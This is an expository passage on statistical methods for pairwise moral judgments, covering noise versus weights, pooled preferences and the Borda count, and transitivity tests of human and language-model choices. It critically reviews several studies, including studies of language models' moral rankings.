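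The noise scale cancels out when we divide one of a judge's coefficients by another. A judge whose weights are 2 for age and 1 for drinking has coefficients of 2 and 1 at a noise scale of 1, and 1 and 0.5 at a noise scale of 2. Age counts twice as much as drinking in both cases. This works only if the judge's noise scale is the same in every question. If questions about drinking confuse the judge more than questions about age, the difference in noise changes the ratio.

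### Comparing groups

Suppose three groups take the kidney survey. Group A has the coefficients from the original survey, and the other two are invented:

| Feature | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being 70 | −2.42 | −1.21 | −1.21 |
| Frequent drinking | −2.03 | −1.02 | −2.03 |
| Cancer | −1.23 | −0.62 | −0.62 |

In 1993 Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere, who studied consumer choice, proposed a test of whether two groups differ only in noise. If they do, every coefficient in one group is the same multiple of the matching coefficient in the other. The researcher fits the two groups separately, then together, with one set of coefficients and a single multiplier that rescales them all for one of the groups. If the joint fit is much worse, the groups must differ in their weights as well.

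Group B would pass this test, because halving all of A's coefficients gives B's. B may have the same values as A and twice the noise, or it may have the same noise and care half as much about all three features, so passing the test shows only that a difference in noise is enough to explain the data. Group C would fail with enough data, but this could be because C has the same noise as A and cares half as much about age and cancer, or because C has twice the noise and cares twice as much about drinking. With only one feature, two groups whose coefficients have the same sign always pass, since a multiplier can turn one coefficient into the other.

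The sociologist Paul Allison raised the same problem in 1999 using data on the promotion of biochemists. Publishing articles seemed to help men more than women, but he pointed out that the difference could arise if women's careers depended more on things missing from the data. His remedy assumes that at least one feature has the same weight in both groups and measures the other weights relative to it. If we assume this about drinking, groups A and C are equally noisy and C cares less about age. If we assume it about age, C is noisier and cares more about drinking. We can't tell from the choices which assumption is right.

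Carina Mood, also a sociologist, recommended in 2010 that researchers compare effects on probability. Omitted features distort these effects much less, as long as the omitted features are unrelated to those in the model. The effects still shrink when a judge is noisier, as with the 73% and 62% in the first example. They are good for comparing what two groups do, but not for telling whether the groups hold the same values.

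*The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* allows for both kinds of difference. Each person has a multiplier that raises or lowers all their coefficients together, and personal deviations in particular coefficients. The paper compares this model with models that allow only one kind of difference, using ten data sets. The two kinds are still hard to separate, because a model in which the coefficients can be freely correlated may also make them rise and fall together, without any difference in noise.

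In moral surveys, comparing ratios of coefficients or the order of items is therefore safer than comparing the size of a single coefficient.

### Share of judges and strength of preference

Most surveys combine everyone's answers and fit one set of scores. The gap between two scores then depends on how many judges prefer each option, not how strongly they feel. If 60% of judges always choose x over y and the other 40% always choose y, their answers on this pair alone imply a score gap of log 1.5, or about 0.41, even if the 60% barely prefer x and the 40% are horrified by it.

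*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of an AI assistant that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose these users make up 80% of all users and each loses 1 unit of value from seeing the information, while each of the other 20% gains 20 units. Showing the information adds 3.2 units per user on average. But leaving it out wins 80% of the comparisons, so showing it scores 1.39 lower.

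They also prove that no method can reliably recover average values from pooled choices. Their proof uses two imaginary populations in which everyone values option a at 0. In the first, half the people value option b at 3 and half at −1, for an average of 1. In the second, half value it at 1 and half at −3, for an average of −1. Both populations split evenly between a and b, so their pooled choices are identical, even though b has the higher average value in the first population and a has the higher average value in the second.

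Strength of feeling has some influence when individual judges are inconsistent, because a judge with a weak preference sometimes picks the other option. This influence is limited, since a judge who chooses y 99% of the time can choose it at most one percentage point more often, even if their preference becomes ten times as strong. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that the judges' average scores cannot be recovered from their pooled choices, even when every judge follows a Bradley-Terry model. If 70% of judges have a score gap of 1.79 in favour of x and 30% have a gap of 20 in favour of y, x wins 60% of the choices even though the average gap is about 4.7 in favour of y. That average is meaningful only if one unit of noise is worth the same to every judge.

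When each judge answers only one question, the researcher also can't tell whether a population is indifferent between two options or evenly split between strong opposing views. Asking each judge about the pair twice would help, because people with strong views give the same answer both times, while indifferent people do so only half the time. Halpern and colleagues report that, for scores based on features, two comparisons per judge are enough to recover the full distribution of preferences under mild conditions. The distinction matters to anyone who would rather choose an option everybody finds acceptable than one that half the population wants and the other half hates.

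### Bradley-Terry scores and the Borda count

With three or more items, pooled scores can contradict the majority. Suppose 55% of judges rank three patients x, y, z, from best to worst, and 45% rank them y, z, x. Every judge is perfectly consistent, and the survey asks about each pair equally often. The Bradley-Terry model gives y a score of 0.53, x a score of 0 and z a score of −0.99:

| Choice | Observed share | Predicted share |
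|---|---|---|
| x over y | 55% | 37% |
| x over z | 55% | 73% |
| y over z | 100% | 82% |

Of the judges, 55% rank x first, y second and z last, and the other 45% rank y first, z second and x last. A majority therefore prefers x to each of the others, but y comes first in the pooled ranking because it has the highest average win rate, at 72.5%, compared with 55% for x and 22.5% for z.

When every pair has the same number of answers, the scores rank the items by total wins. This holds whatever the judges' preferences are, as long as each item has its own score. To see why, count each item as having a win rate of 1/2 against itself. The fitted model matches each item's overall win rate exactly, so the win rate of an item with score t is the average of 1 / (1 + e^(s − t)) over the scores s of all the items. This formula is the same for every item and rises with t, so an item with a higher win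 rate must have a higher score.

Ranking items by their average win rate gives the same order as the Borda rule, which awards an item one point for every rival that a judge ranks below it. With 100 judges, x earns 110 points, y earns 145 and z earns 45. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation back to Zermelo, although Zermelo and several later writers assumed that the choices really came from a Bradley-Terry model. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the ranking still follows the Borda count when that assumption fails because the judges disagree or because the data omit something else that affects their answers. The result also holds when the researcher adds a penalty for large scores.

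In one of their examples, the ranking conflicts with both the majority and the average value:

| Item | Value to the judges | Average value | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 for 60% of them, 0 for 40% | 6 | 60% |
| b | 3 for 90%, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 65% |
| c | 2 for everyone | 2 | 25% |

The 10% who value b at 1 are among those who value a at 0. In every pair, most judges choose the item with the higher average value. But b wins more comparisons overall because it beats c more often than a does, so b gets the highest score.

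The problem disappears if judges' values vary around each item's average independently and in the same way for every item. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under a mild further condition, the fitted scores then rank the items by average value. The assumption about how values vary is plausible for judges who share the same values and make random mistakes, but less plausible when a few items are far more divisive than the rest.

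Some people defend the Borda rule. In the first example, y is everyone's first or second choice, while x is the last choice of 45% of the judges, so a committee looking for a compromise might well choose y. Halpern and colleagues explain that critics usually object to the rule because it favours bland options over distinctive ones that attract both strong support and strong opposition. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the conflict with majorities among the known faults that Bradley-Terry fitting inherits from the rule. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) objects that a single highest-scoring option can't represent a population without a clear collective favourite, and proposes reflecting different views in proportion to how many people hold them.

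Judges may also have a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 55% in the first example claimed to rank the patients x, z, y, x would come first with a win rate of 55%, followed by z with 50% and y with 45%. Participants in an anonymous academic survey have little reason to do this, but they would have more if they knew that the scores would determine who gets a kidney.

### How the survey design affects the ranking

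In the same example, every judge ranks z directly below y, so patient z could be a slightly worse version of y, such as the same person with an additional minor illness. If the survey included only x and y, x would come first with 55% of the choices. Adding z puts y first, even though no judge has changed their mind about x or y.

Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that ordinary Bradley-Terry scores are sensitive to near-duplicates of this kind. Their remedy is to weight each item by the share of all possible items that are closer to it than to any other item in the survey. Two near-duplicates then split the weight that one would have had alone. This requires a measure of how similar two items are, which is open to dispute for moral cases.

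The ranking also depends on how often the survey asks about each pair. If it includes the pair x and y more than four and a half times as often as each other pair, x comes first. Surveys that choose their questions adaptively tend to concentrate on evenly matched pairs, and x and y are more evenly matched than y and z. When judges disagree, such a survey may therefore produce a different ranking from one that asks about every pair equally often, even with unlimited data.

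When features determine the scores, the model can contradict a preference that every judge shares. Suppose every judge would save a 10-year-old rather than a 1-year-old, and either child rather than a 70-year-old. If the score changes steadily with age, the model has to rank the three from youngest to oldest or from oldest to youngest. The two comparisons with the 70-year-old involve the largest age differences, so the fitted age coefficient is negative and the 1-year-old scores higher than the 10-year-old. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a broad family of methods that fit scores as weighted sums of features, including the Bradley-Terry model, can violate unanimous preferences.

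### Measuring disagreement about each item

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest estimating a range of values for each item instead of a single score. In one version of their method, each item has a mean m and a standard deviation d, and the probability of choosing a over b is

Φ( [m(a) − m(b)] / √(d(a)² + d(b)²) )

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given point. This is a Thurstone model with a separate amount of noise for each item, but they interpret the noise as the effect of missing information, such as who is judging or what standard they are using.

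The researchers tested the idea on comparisons of chatbot responses, some judged by which response was more helpful and others by which was less harmful. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to relabel half of the data by the opposite standard, so that the type of question no longer revealed which standard applied. The item means accounted for 89% of the variation in value when the model learned only from judgments of helpfulness, and 77% when it learned only from judgments of harmlessness. The figure fell to 53% when the two were mixed, so the method detected the conflict even though the data didn't show which standard each answer followed.

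A large standard deviation for an item could come from two groups of judges with opposite views or from individual judges who change their minds from one occasion to the next. To tell these apart, the researcher has to keep track of which answers came from the same person.

### A separate set of coefficients for each judge

Freedman used a random-coefficient model, which treats each person's coefficients as a draw from a distribution shared by the whole population. Fitting a separate model to each judge would be simpler, but each participant in the kidney survey answered only 28 questions, and the estimated age coefficient would be infinite for anyone who always chose the younger patient. Economists call Freedman's version the Berry-Levinsohn-Pakes model, after the three researchers who used it to study the demand for cars.

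Let β be a person's list of coefficients for age, drinking and cancer, and let β·x be the score it gives to a patient with features x. The model assumes that β follows a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which records how much people differ in each coefficient and how those differences go together. The likelihood of person k's answers is

L(k) = average over β of the product over all pairs (i, j) of e^(β·x(chosen)) / [e^(β·x(i)) + e^(β·x(j))]

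Each factor in the product is the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability of one answer. The program searches for the μ and Σ that maximize the average of log L(k) across participants. The average over β usually has no exact formula, so programs approximate it using many random draws of β.

The product is inside the average because each person uses the same β for all 28 questions. Suppose half of the population has a coefficient of 2 for some feature and half has −2. Pooled answers split evenly, as if the feature didn't matter. But if each person answers two questions about it, their answers both favor the feature or both oppose it 79% of the time, compared with 50% if everyone were indifferent to it. The model uses this agreement between a person's answers to estimate how much people differ.

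Freedman then changed how the simulated kidney exchange set its priorities. Whenever a patient and donor entered the exchange, the program drew a new β and used it to score everyone who could receive that donor's kidney. The draw represented a random member of the surveyed population, not that particular donor. To evaluate the results, Freedman ranked the eight patient profiles according to each draw and recorded where the patient who received the kidney stood, with 1 as the best rank. The median results over 50 simulations of five years each were:

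| Method | Average rank of the matched patient |
|---|---|
| Random draws from the population | 3.24 |
| One set of pooled scores | 3.66 |
| Equal weight for every patient | 4.06 |

The number of transplants hardly changed. The improvement in rank is weak evidence that the new method satisfies people better, because Freedman measured the ranks with the same random draws that the program used to choose the patients. A method designed to follow those draws will do better by this measure. A stronger test would compare the matches with the preferences of participants whose answers were not used to fit the model.

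The change in who received a kidney is easier to interpret. With pooled scores, the exchange almost always found a match for patients with the most popular profile. With random draws, the profiles' matching rates fell between their rates under pooled scores and under equal weights, so a minority view sometimes decided a case instead of always losing. The drawback is that two identical patients may have different priority because the program happened to draw different coefficients.

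Freedman does not report the fitted μ and Σ, so readers can't see whether people disagreed more about age or about drinking. Because the model assumes that coefficients are normally distributed, a mean age coefficient of 2.4 in favour of the young with a standard deviation of 1.5 would imply that about 5% of people favour the old, even if nobody in the survey did. The normal distribution would also represent two opposing groups as a single broad peak. People with large coefficients for all three features may care more about those features or may just answer more carefully, so some of the variation that Σ measures may come from differences in how noisy people's answers are.

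### Moral violations judged by British and American respondents

A hierarchical model can also estimate separate scores for groups of people and for categories of items. Blumenau and Lauderdale (2023), in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Very Similar Sets of Foundations*, used such models to test a claim from moral foundations theory, which holds that moral judgment rests on intuitions about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The claim is that liberals rely mainly on the first two and conservatives on all five. Most of the evidence comes from a questionnaire that asks people to rate abstract statements, such as how relevant "whether or not someone was harmed" is to their moral thinking.

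Blumenau and Lauderdale objected that the theory is about fast intuitions, while the questionnaire asks people to describe their own principles. They instead showed people pairs of short descriptions of wrongful acts and asked which was worse. One pair compared a man who lied about how many days he had taken off work with a man who left his dog out in the rain as punishment. Participants could also answer that the two were about the same. Of the 74 descriptions, most lightly edited from a set by Scott Clifford and colleagues, 26 described violations of care, 14 of authority, 13 of loyalty, 12 of fairness and 9 of sanctity.

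The polling company YouGov ran the survey in February 2022 with 1,598 people in the UK and 2,375 in the US. Each person judged six pairs, which produced 9,472 usable British answers and 14,063 American ones. For each question, the survey first drew two foundations at random and then a violation of each. If it had drawn violations directly from the full list, care would have appeared far more often than sanctity, because the list contained more care violations.

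In the basic model, the gap between the two acts' scores determines the log-odds of calling one worse, and two cut-off points leave room for the answer "about the same". The score of each act has two parts:

score of an act = average for its foundation + deviation of that act

The deviations follow a normal distribution, and the model estimates its spread from the data. This pulls uncertain scores towards the average for their foundation. If the standard error from an act's own data were as large as the typical deviation, its estimate would be about halfway between the score from that data alone and the foundation average. Each act appeared in about 256 British and 380 American comparisons, so most estimates should move much less than halfway.

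On average, respondents in both countries judged violations of care, fairness and sanctity to be worse than violations of authority or loyalty. But the foundation an act violated explained only 37% of the variation in severity among British respondents and 31% among Americans. Most of the variation was between acts that violated the same foundation.

Blumenau and Lauderdale divided respondents into seven ideological groups, from strongly left to strongly right, and let the average for each foundation differ between groups. They assumed that neighbouring groups had similar averages unless the data showed otherwise, which made the estimates for small groups more stable. Conservatives were somewhat less concerned than liberals about violations of care and more concerned about authority and loyalty, as the theory predicts. Concern about fairness and sanctity was almost unrelated to ideology.

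In April 2023 they repeated the survey with 2,321 Americans, replacing the wrongful acts with statements from the questionnaire. This time conservatives gave all five foundations similar weight, while liberals favoured care and fairness. The gap between liberals and conservatives was larger than in the first survey for every foundation except loyalty. The pairwise format and the statistical model stayed the same, so neither can explain the difference in results.

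A further model gave each political group its own score for every act or statement and estimated the correlation between the groups' scores, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Groups compared | Acts, UK | Acts, US | Questionnaire statements, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right | 0.94 (0.88 to 0.97) | 0.91 (0.84 to 0.95) | 0.35 (−0.07 to 0.69) |
| Strongly left and strongly right | 0.61 (0.26 to 0.87) | 0.82 (0.68 to 0.91) | 0.05 (−0.46 to 0.57) |

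The British interval in the bottom row is wide because only 4.5% of the British sample was at the extremes, compared with 23% in the US. Correlations by voting history were even higher, at 0.97 between supporters and opponents of Brexit and 0.95 between Trump and Biden voters.

Correlations are a good choice here because they stay the same when noise shrinks all of a group's scores by the same factor. The estimated averages for the foundations shrink with the scores, so a noisier group would show smaller gaps between foundations even if it had the same values.

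Correlations depend on how much the items differ in severity. Suppose each group's score for an act is a shared severity plus the group's own deviation, and the deviations have a standard deviation of 0.3. If the shared severities have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between two groups is 0.92. If the severities have a standard deviation of only 0.3, the correlation is 0.5, although the groups disagree by the same amount. Blumenau and Lauderdale found a much wider range of scores for the acts than for the questionnaire statements, which may explain part of the lower correlation for the statements. It can't explain all of it, because for most foundations the political differences in average scores were also larger for the statements.

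The choice of acts matters too. Clifford and colleagues wrote the descriptions to avoid openly political content, and a survey that included abortion would probably show less agreement. Blumenau and Lauderdale reply that answers about abortion might reflect party loyalty more than moral intuition. That is a fair reason to leave abortion out when testing the theory, but the correlation of 0.91 therefore applies to everyday wrongs such as neglecting a dog, not to the moral questions that parties campaign on. The evidence on sanctity is also mixed. In an earlier survey of 416 Americans aged 18 to 40, who rated the acts one at a time, Clifford and colleagues found a strong relationship between ideology and judgments about sanctity. Blumenau and Lauderdale attribute the difference from their own results largely to their larger, nationally representative samples and the change in survey design.

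A high correlation between two groups' scores also doesn't mean that their members agree with one another. If 60% of liberals and 60% of conservatives always called one act worse than another, the gap between the two acts' scores would be the same in both groups, even though 40% of each group would reject that order. The survey collected only six answers per person, spread over 74 acts, which is too few to show much about any individual's ranking.

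## Testing whether the choices fit a single scale

Fitting the Bradley-Terry model gives every item a score, whether or not the judge's choices follow a single scale. For example, the circular answers about the three kidney patients produced the same scores as the original answers.

### Comparing predictions with choices

The simplest check is to compare the share of choices the model predicts for each pair with the share the judges actually made.

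| Pair | Predicted | Original answers | Circular answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 64% | 63% | 100% |
| a over c | 71% | 72% | 35% |
| b over c | 59% | 58% | 95% |

To see whether chance could explain the differences, we can square the gap between observed and predicted wins for each pair, divide by np(1 − p), where n is the number of answers and p is the predicted share, and add up the results. If the model is right, the total roughly follows a chi-squared distribution. Its degrees of freedom are the number of pairs minus the number of free scores, which here is 3 − 2 = 1. The total for the original answers is 0.06, and chance alone would produce a larger total about 80% of the time. The total for the circular answers is 176, while chance alone would produce a total above 3.8 only 5% of the time.

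A second check is held-out accuracy. The researcher hides some pairs, fits the model to the rest and predicts the hidden choices. If we hide the pair a and c in the original answers, the model predicts that a wins 70% of the time, because the log-odds for the other two pairs add up to 0.85. The observed share is 72%. The researcher has to hide every answer about a pair, because any answers left in the fitting data would show which item the judge tends to pick.

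Accuracy usually means the percentage of hidden pairs for which the model correctly predicts the more popular item. Mazeika and colleagues measured it this way and found that it rose steadily with the size of the language model. But this measure counts a prediction of 51% as correct even for an item that won 99% of the choices, so it tests the order of the items but barely tests the gaps between them. The squared error between predicted and observed shares tests both the order and the gaps.

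### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

Other checks test whether any scale could fit the choices, without assuming the logistic curve. Suppose a judge chooses a over b at least half the time and b over c at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that the judge also choose a over c at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that the proportion of choices for a over c be at least as large as the larger of the other two proportions.

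Some researchers also test whether a judge could be switching between several complete rankings, drawing one at random for each question. Any ranking that places a above b and b above c must place a above c, which limits the shares that such a mixture can produce. With three items, the share of choices favoring a over b, plus the share favoring b over c, minus the share favoring a over c, must be between 0 and 100%. The table applies these conditions to six imaginary judges.

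| a over b | b over c | a over c | Weak | Strong | Bradley-Terry | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 90% | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 75% | 75% | 80% | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 75% | 75% | 60% | yes | no | no | yes |
| 95% | 95% | 92% | yes | no | no | yes |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | yes | no | no | no |
| 60% | 60% | 40% | no | no | no | yes |

The last judge's majority choices form a cycle, but a mixture of rankings can produce them. A judge who uses the rankings a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b equally often chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a, each two-thirds of the time. Each answer follows a consistent ranking, and the cycle appears only when we combine the answers.

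Weak transitivity is enough to rank the items. A judge in the third row clearly ranks a above b above c, but the sizes of any fitted gaps between them would be hard to interpret, because the judge chooses least consistently between a and c, the two items farthest apart on the scale.

### Counting cycles

A simpler measure is the share of triads, or sets of three items, whose majority choices form a cycle. If a judge flips a coin for every pair, 25% of triads are cycles on average, so this is a natural benchmark for choices with no order. The benchmark for choices that fit a single scale is above zero, because noise alone produces some cycles. For example, if three items have Bradley-Terry scores of 2, 1 and 0, and a judge who fits the model perfectly answers one question about each pair, the answers form a cycle 13% of the time. Asking each question many times and taking the majority makes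 these cycles rarer, so cycle rates from surveys with different numbers of repeats are not comparable.

Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) raised a related objection to *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, which scored each participant on a numerical index of intransitivity. They argued in a commentary that the index was not based on a model of how people choose, and they reclassified the participants by testing weak stochastic transitivity and a mixture of rankings.

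A single scale can also fail among items of similar value even when the cycle count is low and held-out accuracy is high. Suppose a survey covers 30 patients in ten ranked groups of three. The judge almost always prefers a patient from a higher group to one from a lower group. Within each group, the judge chooses the first patient over the second, the second over the third and the third over the first, each 70% of the time.

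If the researcher hides one pair at a time, the model correctly predicts all 405 pairs that cross groups. It gets all 30 pairs within groups wrong, because the two visible comparisons in each cycle imply the opposite of the hidden one. Its overall accuracy is still 93% (405 out of 435), and only 10 of the 4,060 possible triads, about 0.25%, are cycles. A researcher would see the failure within groups by reporting accuracy separately for pairs with close scores and pairs with distant ones.

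### Twenty-eight people

In *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues (2025) tested whether each person's moral choices are transitive. Each of the 28 participants' answers fitted a single ranking with noise, meaning that the person followed the ranking at least half the time on every pair. A stricter version that allowed fewer departures from the ranking fitted poorly. All 28 participants' answers also fitted a mixture of rankings, and a Bayesian model comparison favoured the mixture.

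These results give some support to ranking a person's moral values, since nobody's choices required a true cycle. They give less support to the idea that people follow one fixed scale and occasionally slip, because the stricter version should then have done better. A person whose priorities shift between questions could produce the same data, and a single set of scores would describe that person's average leaning. Also, when the model fits, this means only that the answers did not contradict it. If a person truly chose one option 49% of the time where the ranking requires at least 50%, the violation would be very hard to detect from a limited number of answers.

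### Five language models and seven moral principles

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of five language models. The researchers used short descriptions of wrongful acts from the collection by Clifford and colleagues. Each act violated one of seven principles: authority, loyalty, fairness, liberty, sanctity, care for people's feelings or care for physical well-being. The researchers sorted the acts into six blocks by severity, with one act per principle in each block. Seven acts make 21 pairs, and the model chose the morally worse act in each pair. They tested each block in both presentation orders, which produced 12 sets of choices per model.

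Before a language model writes a word, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Wasson and colleagues used the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2" as the shares for the two situations, so they did not need to repeat the questions.

They tested each set against three descriptions: a single ranking followed at least 50% of the time on every pair, a single ranking followed at least 90% of the time on every pair, and a mixture of rankings. With seven items, meeting the three-item condition does not guarantee that a mixture fits, so they checked by computer whether some weighting of the 5,040 possible rankings would reproduce the 21 shares. The table's last column counts the cycles they list for the sets that failed the first test. Each model has 12 × 35 = 420 triads.

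| Model | Single ranking at 50% | Single ranking at 90% | Mixture of rankings | Cycles among 420 triads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 | 5 | 2 (0.5%) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 4 (1.0%) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 | 9 (2.1%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | 10 (2.4%) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 | 14 (3.3%) |
| All five | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 | 39 of 2,100 (1.9%) |

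The 36 out of 60 sets that passed are far more than chance would produce. Only 0.24% of the ways to decide 21 pairs form a complete ranking, so a model that decided each pair by coin flip would almost never pass. Of the 24 sets that failed, 15 did so narrowly, with only one cyclic triad. In those sets, the three acts in the cycle sit next to each other in the order, and every other act ranks either above all three or below all three. The test also counts shares of 49.9% and 50.1% as opposite preferences, so two nearly equal acts can make a set fail.

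The low figure for mixtures is harder to explain away. A model that switched between several moral outlooks should pass this test, but 47 of the 60 sets failed it. Many failed because the model was nearly certain about two pairs and much less certain about the third, as in the fifth row of the earlier table.

### Reversing the situations

Wasson and colleagues also compared the results for the two presentation orders. Swapping the situations changed the ranking, or the list of cycles where there was no ranking, in 26 of 30 cases (five models with six blocks each). Some changes were small, such as GPT-5.2 swapping authority and sanctity in the middle of its ranking, but others were close to complete reversals. In the fourth severity block, Grok placed physical care first, sanctity second and loyalty last, but when the situations were swapped, it placed emotional care first, physical care sixth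 and sanctity last. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent model, with the same result in both orders for three of its six blocks.

A model can pass the single-ranking test through position effects alone. If it ignores the content and always answers "1", and the survey always lists authority before fairness and fairness before loyalty, its answers form a perfect ranking in that order. They would pass at 50%, at 90% and as a mixture. Reversing the order of the situations would reverse the ranking. Grok's near-reversal looks like a partial case of this, so passing in one presentation order is weak evidence that a model ranks the acts.

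The researchers then averaged each model's 12 shares for every pair of principles, as many studies do. After this averaging, four of the five models fitted both a single ranking at 50% and a mixture, with physical care first and loyalty last in all four. Gemini's average fitted a mixture, although none of its 12 separate sets did. Llama's average was less consistent than any of its separate sets, with 11 cycles among its 35 triads compared with five in the worst set.

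Averaging can create a fit because it pulls the shares towards 50%, and shares near 50% easily satisfy the mixture condition. With three items, any shares between a third and two-thirds satisfy it. For example, if the shares choosing A over B, B over C and C over A are 100%, 100% and 50% in one set and 0%, 0% and 50% in another, neither set fits a mixture of rankings, but their average of 50% on every pair does.

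Wasson and colleagues call the averaged rankings an artifact and write that they match none of the models' separate sets, but GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is the one it gave in both presentation orders of the fourth block. Averaging over presentation orders is a reasonable way to remove a position effect, but averaging over severity blocks is more questionable because each block contains different acts, so a judge with stable values could give different rankings in different blocks. Human raters considered the physical-care violation more serious than the loyalty violation in every block, so the averaged rankings may partly reflect which acts the researchers had available.

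These results also apply only to immediate answers. The researchers ran all five models with reasoning switched off and took the probabilities from the first token. They point out that models sometimes reach a different conclusion when they can write out their reasoning first, and leave open whether doing so makes the choices more transitive.

Wasson and colleagues list the study of 28 people among those that pool answers across items, so its closest counterpart is the averaged result, where four of five models passed, rather than the 36 of 60 separate sets.

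### A test of strong transitivity

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair in four sets of 50 items. Two sets involved factual comparisons, of US city populations and of atomic half-lives. In the other two, the models chose which of two jokes was funnier and which of two Moral Machine characters a self-driving car should sacrifice. The models answered each question repeatedly, with four wordings and with the items in both orders.

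The researchers measured how far each triad falls short of strong transitivity. A triad with shares of 75%, 75% and 60%, for example, falls short by 15 percentage points. They averaged this shortfall over all triads, then estimated how large the average would be if a single scale existed. For this estimate, they assumed that the share for each pair depends only on the difference between the two items' average win rates, and fitted a curve that never falls as this difference grows. They then simulated 1,000 data sets from the curve. Average win rates stand in for the unknown scores, an approximation that works best when the scores are not too spread out.

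The observed shortfall exceeded the simulated one in nearly all cases. It also did so within every fixed combination of wording and presentation order, so pooling different prompts cannot fully explain the excess. (Chawla and colleagues give the significance level for these narrower tests as 0.01 in one place and 0.05 in another.) For the Moral Machine items, the excess was typically between 2.6 and 9.2 percentage points, depending on the model. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, it was 0.02 points, which is statistically significant but too small to matter.

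The labels on the options may account for some of the excess. The algorithm published by Chawla and colleagues randomly assigns letters to the two items once per pair, then keeps them for every wording and both orders. If a model prefers some letters to others, the item with the preferred letter has an advantage every time the pair appears. This preference alone would make three equally valued items form a cycle a quarter of the time. The researchers checked wording and order separately, but did not check labels. Licht and colleagues found that swapping labels can reverse a language model's choice.

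### When one scale breaks strong transitivity

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering can explain the choices under any noise that is independent and identically distributed across items. The second half of that sentence matters, because one scale can violate strong transitivity if some items are noisier than others. Take a Thurstone model with these values:

| Item | Score | Standard deviation of the noise |
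|---|---|---|
| a | 1.5 | 3 |
| b | 1 | 0.5 |
| c | 0 | 0.5 |

The formula for a Thurstone model with separate noise for each item gives these shares:

- a over b: Φ(0.5 / 3.04) = 57%
- b over c: Φ(1 / 0.71) = 92%
- a over c: Φ(1.5 / 3.04) = 69%

Strong transitivity requires a to beat c at least 92% of the time, but a beats c only 69% of the time. This 23-point shortfall occurs even though each item has one fixed score and there are no competing rankings.

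Mazeika and colleagues fitted a Thurstone model with a separate variance for each outcome. A failure of strong transitivity is evidence against Bradley-Terry scores and Thurstone's Case V, but it doesn't refute the scores from Mazeika and colleagues' model. A cycle would, because in a Thurstone model with independent noise, the item with the higher score always wins more than half the time, so weak transitivity holds whatever the variances are. Chawla and colleagues show one cycle, in which GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and, by a wide margin, the old woman rather than the athlete.

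### Mixtures of Bradley-Terry scales

To explain the failures, Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model has several scales and draws one of them for each answer. They compare this to a parliament, since votes by consistent members can add up to a cycle. Their mixture Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of choosing item i over item j as

P(i over j) = sum over k of π(k) × [ α(k)/2 + (1 − α(k)) / (1 + e^(s(j,k) − s(i,k))) ]

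Here π(k) is the probability of drawing scale k, s(i,k) is item i's score on that scale, and α(k) is the probability that the answer is a coin flip. Suppose i leads j by 2 on one scale, which a model uses 60% of the time, and trails j by 2 on another, which it uses 40% of the time. If a tenth of the answers are coin flips, i wins 84% of the choices on the first scale and 16% on the second, or 57% overall.

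The fitting method allows up to five scales and estimates the weight of each. Chawla and colleagues summarise the weights as an effective number of scales, which is 2 for two equally weighted scales and about 1.4 for two scales weighted 90 to 10. The table shows this number for the Moral Machine items, beside the excess shortfall from the strong-transitivity test.

| Judge | Effective number of scales | Excess shortfall, in percentage points |
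|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 8.6 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 9.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 8.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 7.8 |
| Human participants | 2.6 | – |

Gemma 4 31B tended to spare children and pregnant women and to sacrifice executives and criminals. The human answers, which pool many people, split into three scales. The largest, with 59% of the weight, resembled Gemma 4's scale (rank correlation 0.68). The second, with 26%, ranked doctors and executives above children and pregnant women. The third was unrelated to Gemma 4's. Gemma 3 12B had two scales, neither of which matched either of the two main human scales. Its overall ranking was almost unrelated to Gemma 4's (correlation 0.06).

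The mixture has many more parameters than a single scale, so it will always fit its training data at least as well. Chawla and colleagues therefore hid a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted their shares. The mixture matched or beat a single Bradley-Terry scale in most cases, with or without coin flips added to the single scale. The largest gains were on the Moral Machine and half-life questions. This is good evidence that one Bradley-Terry scale fails to capture a regular pattern in the choices, since a label effect that varied randomly from pair to pair would not help predict hidden pairs.

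It is weaker evidence that the models hold several sets of values. An item that scores high on one scale and low on another behaves much like an item with unusually large noise, so a mixture can imitate a Thurstone model with unequal variances. Chawla and colleagues did not include that model in the comparison. They acknowledge that they cannot distinguish several scales from noise correlated across items, and that they have no evidence beyond the choices for the scales they found.

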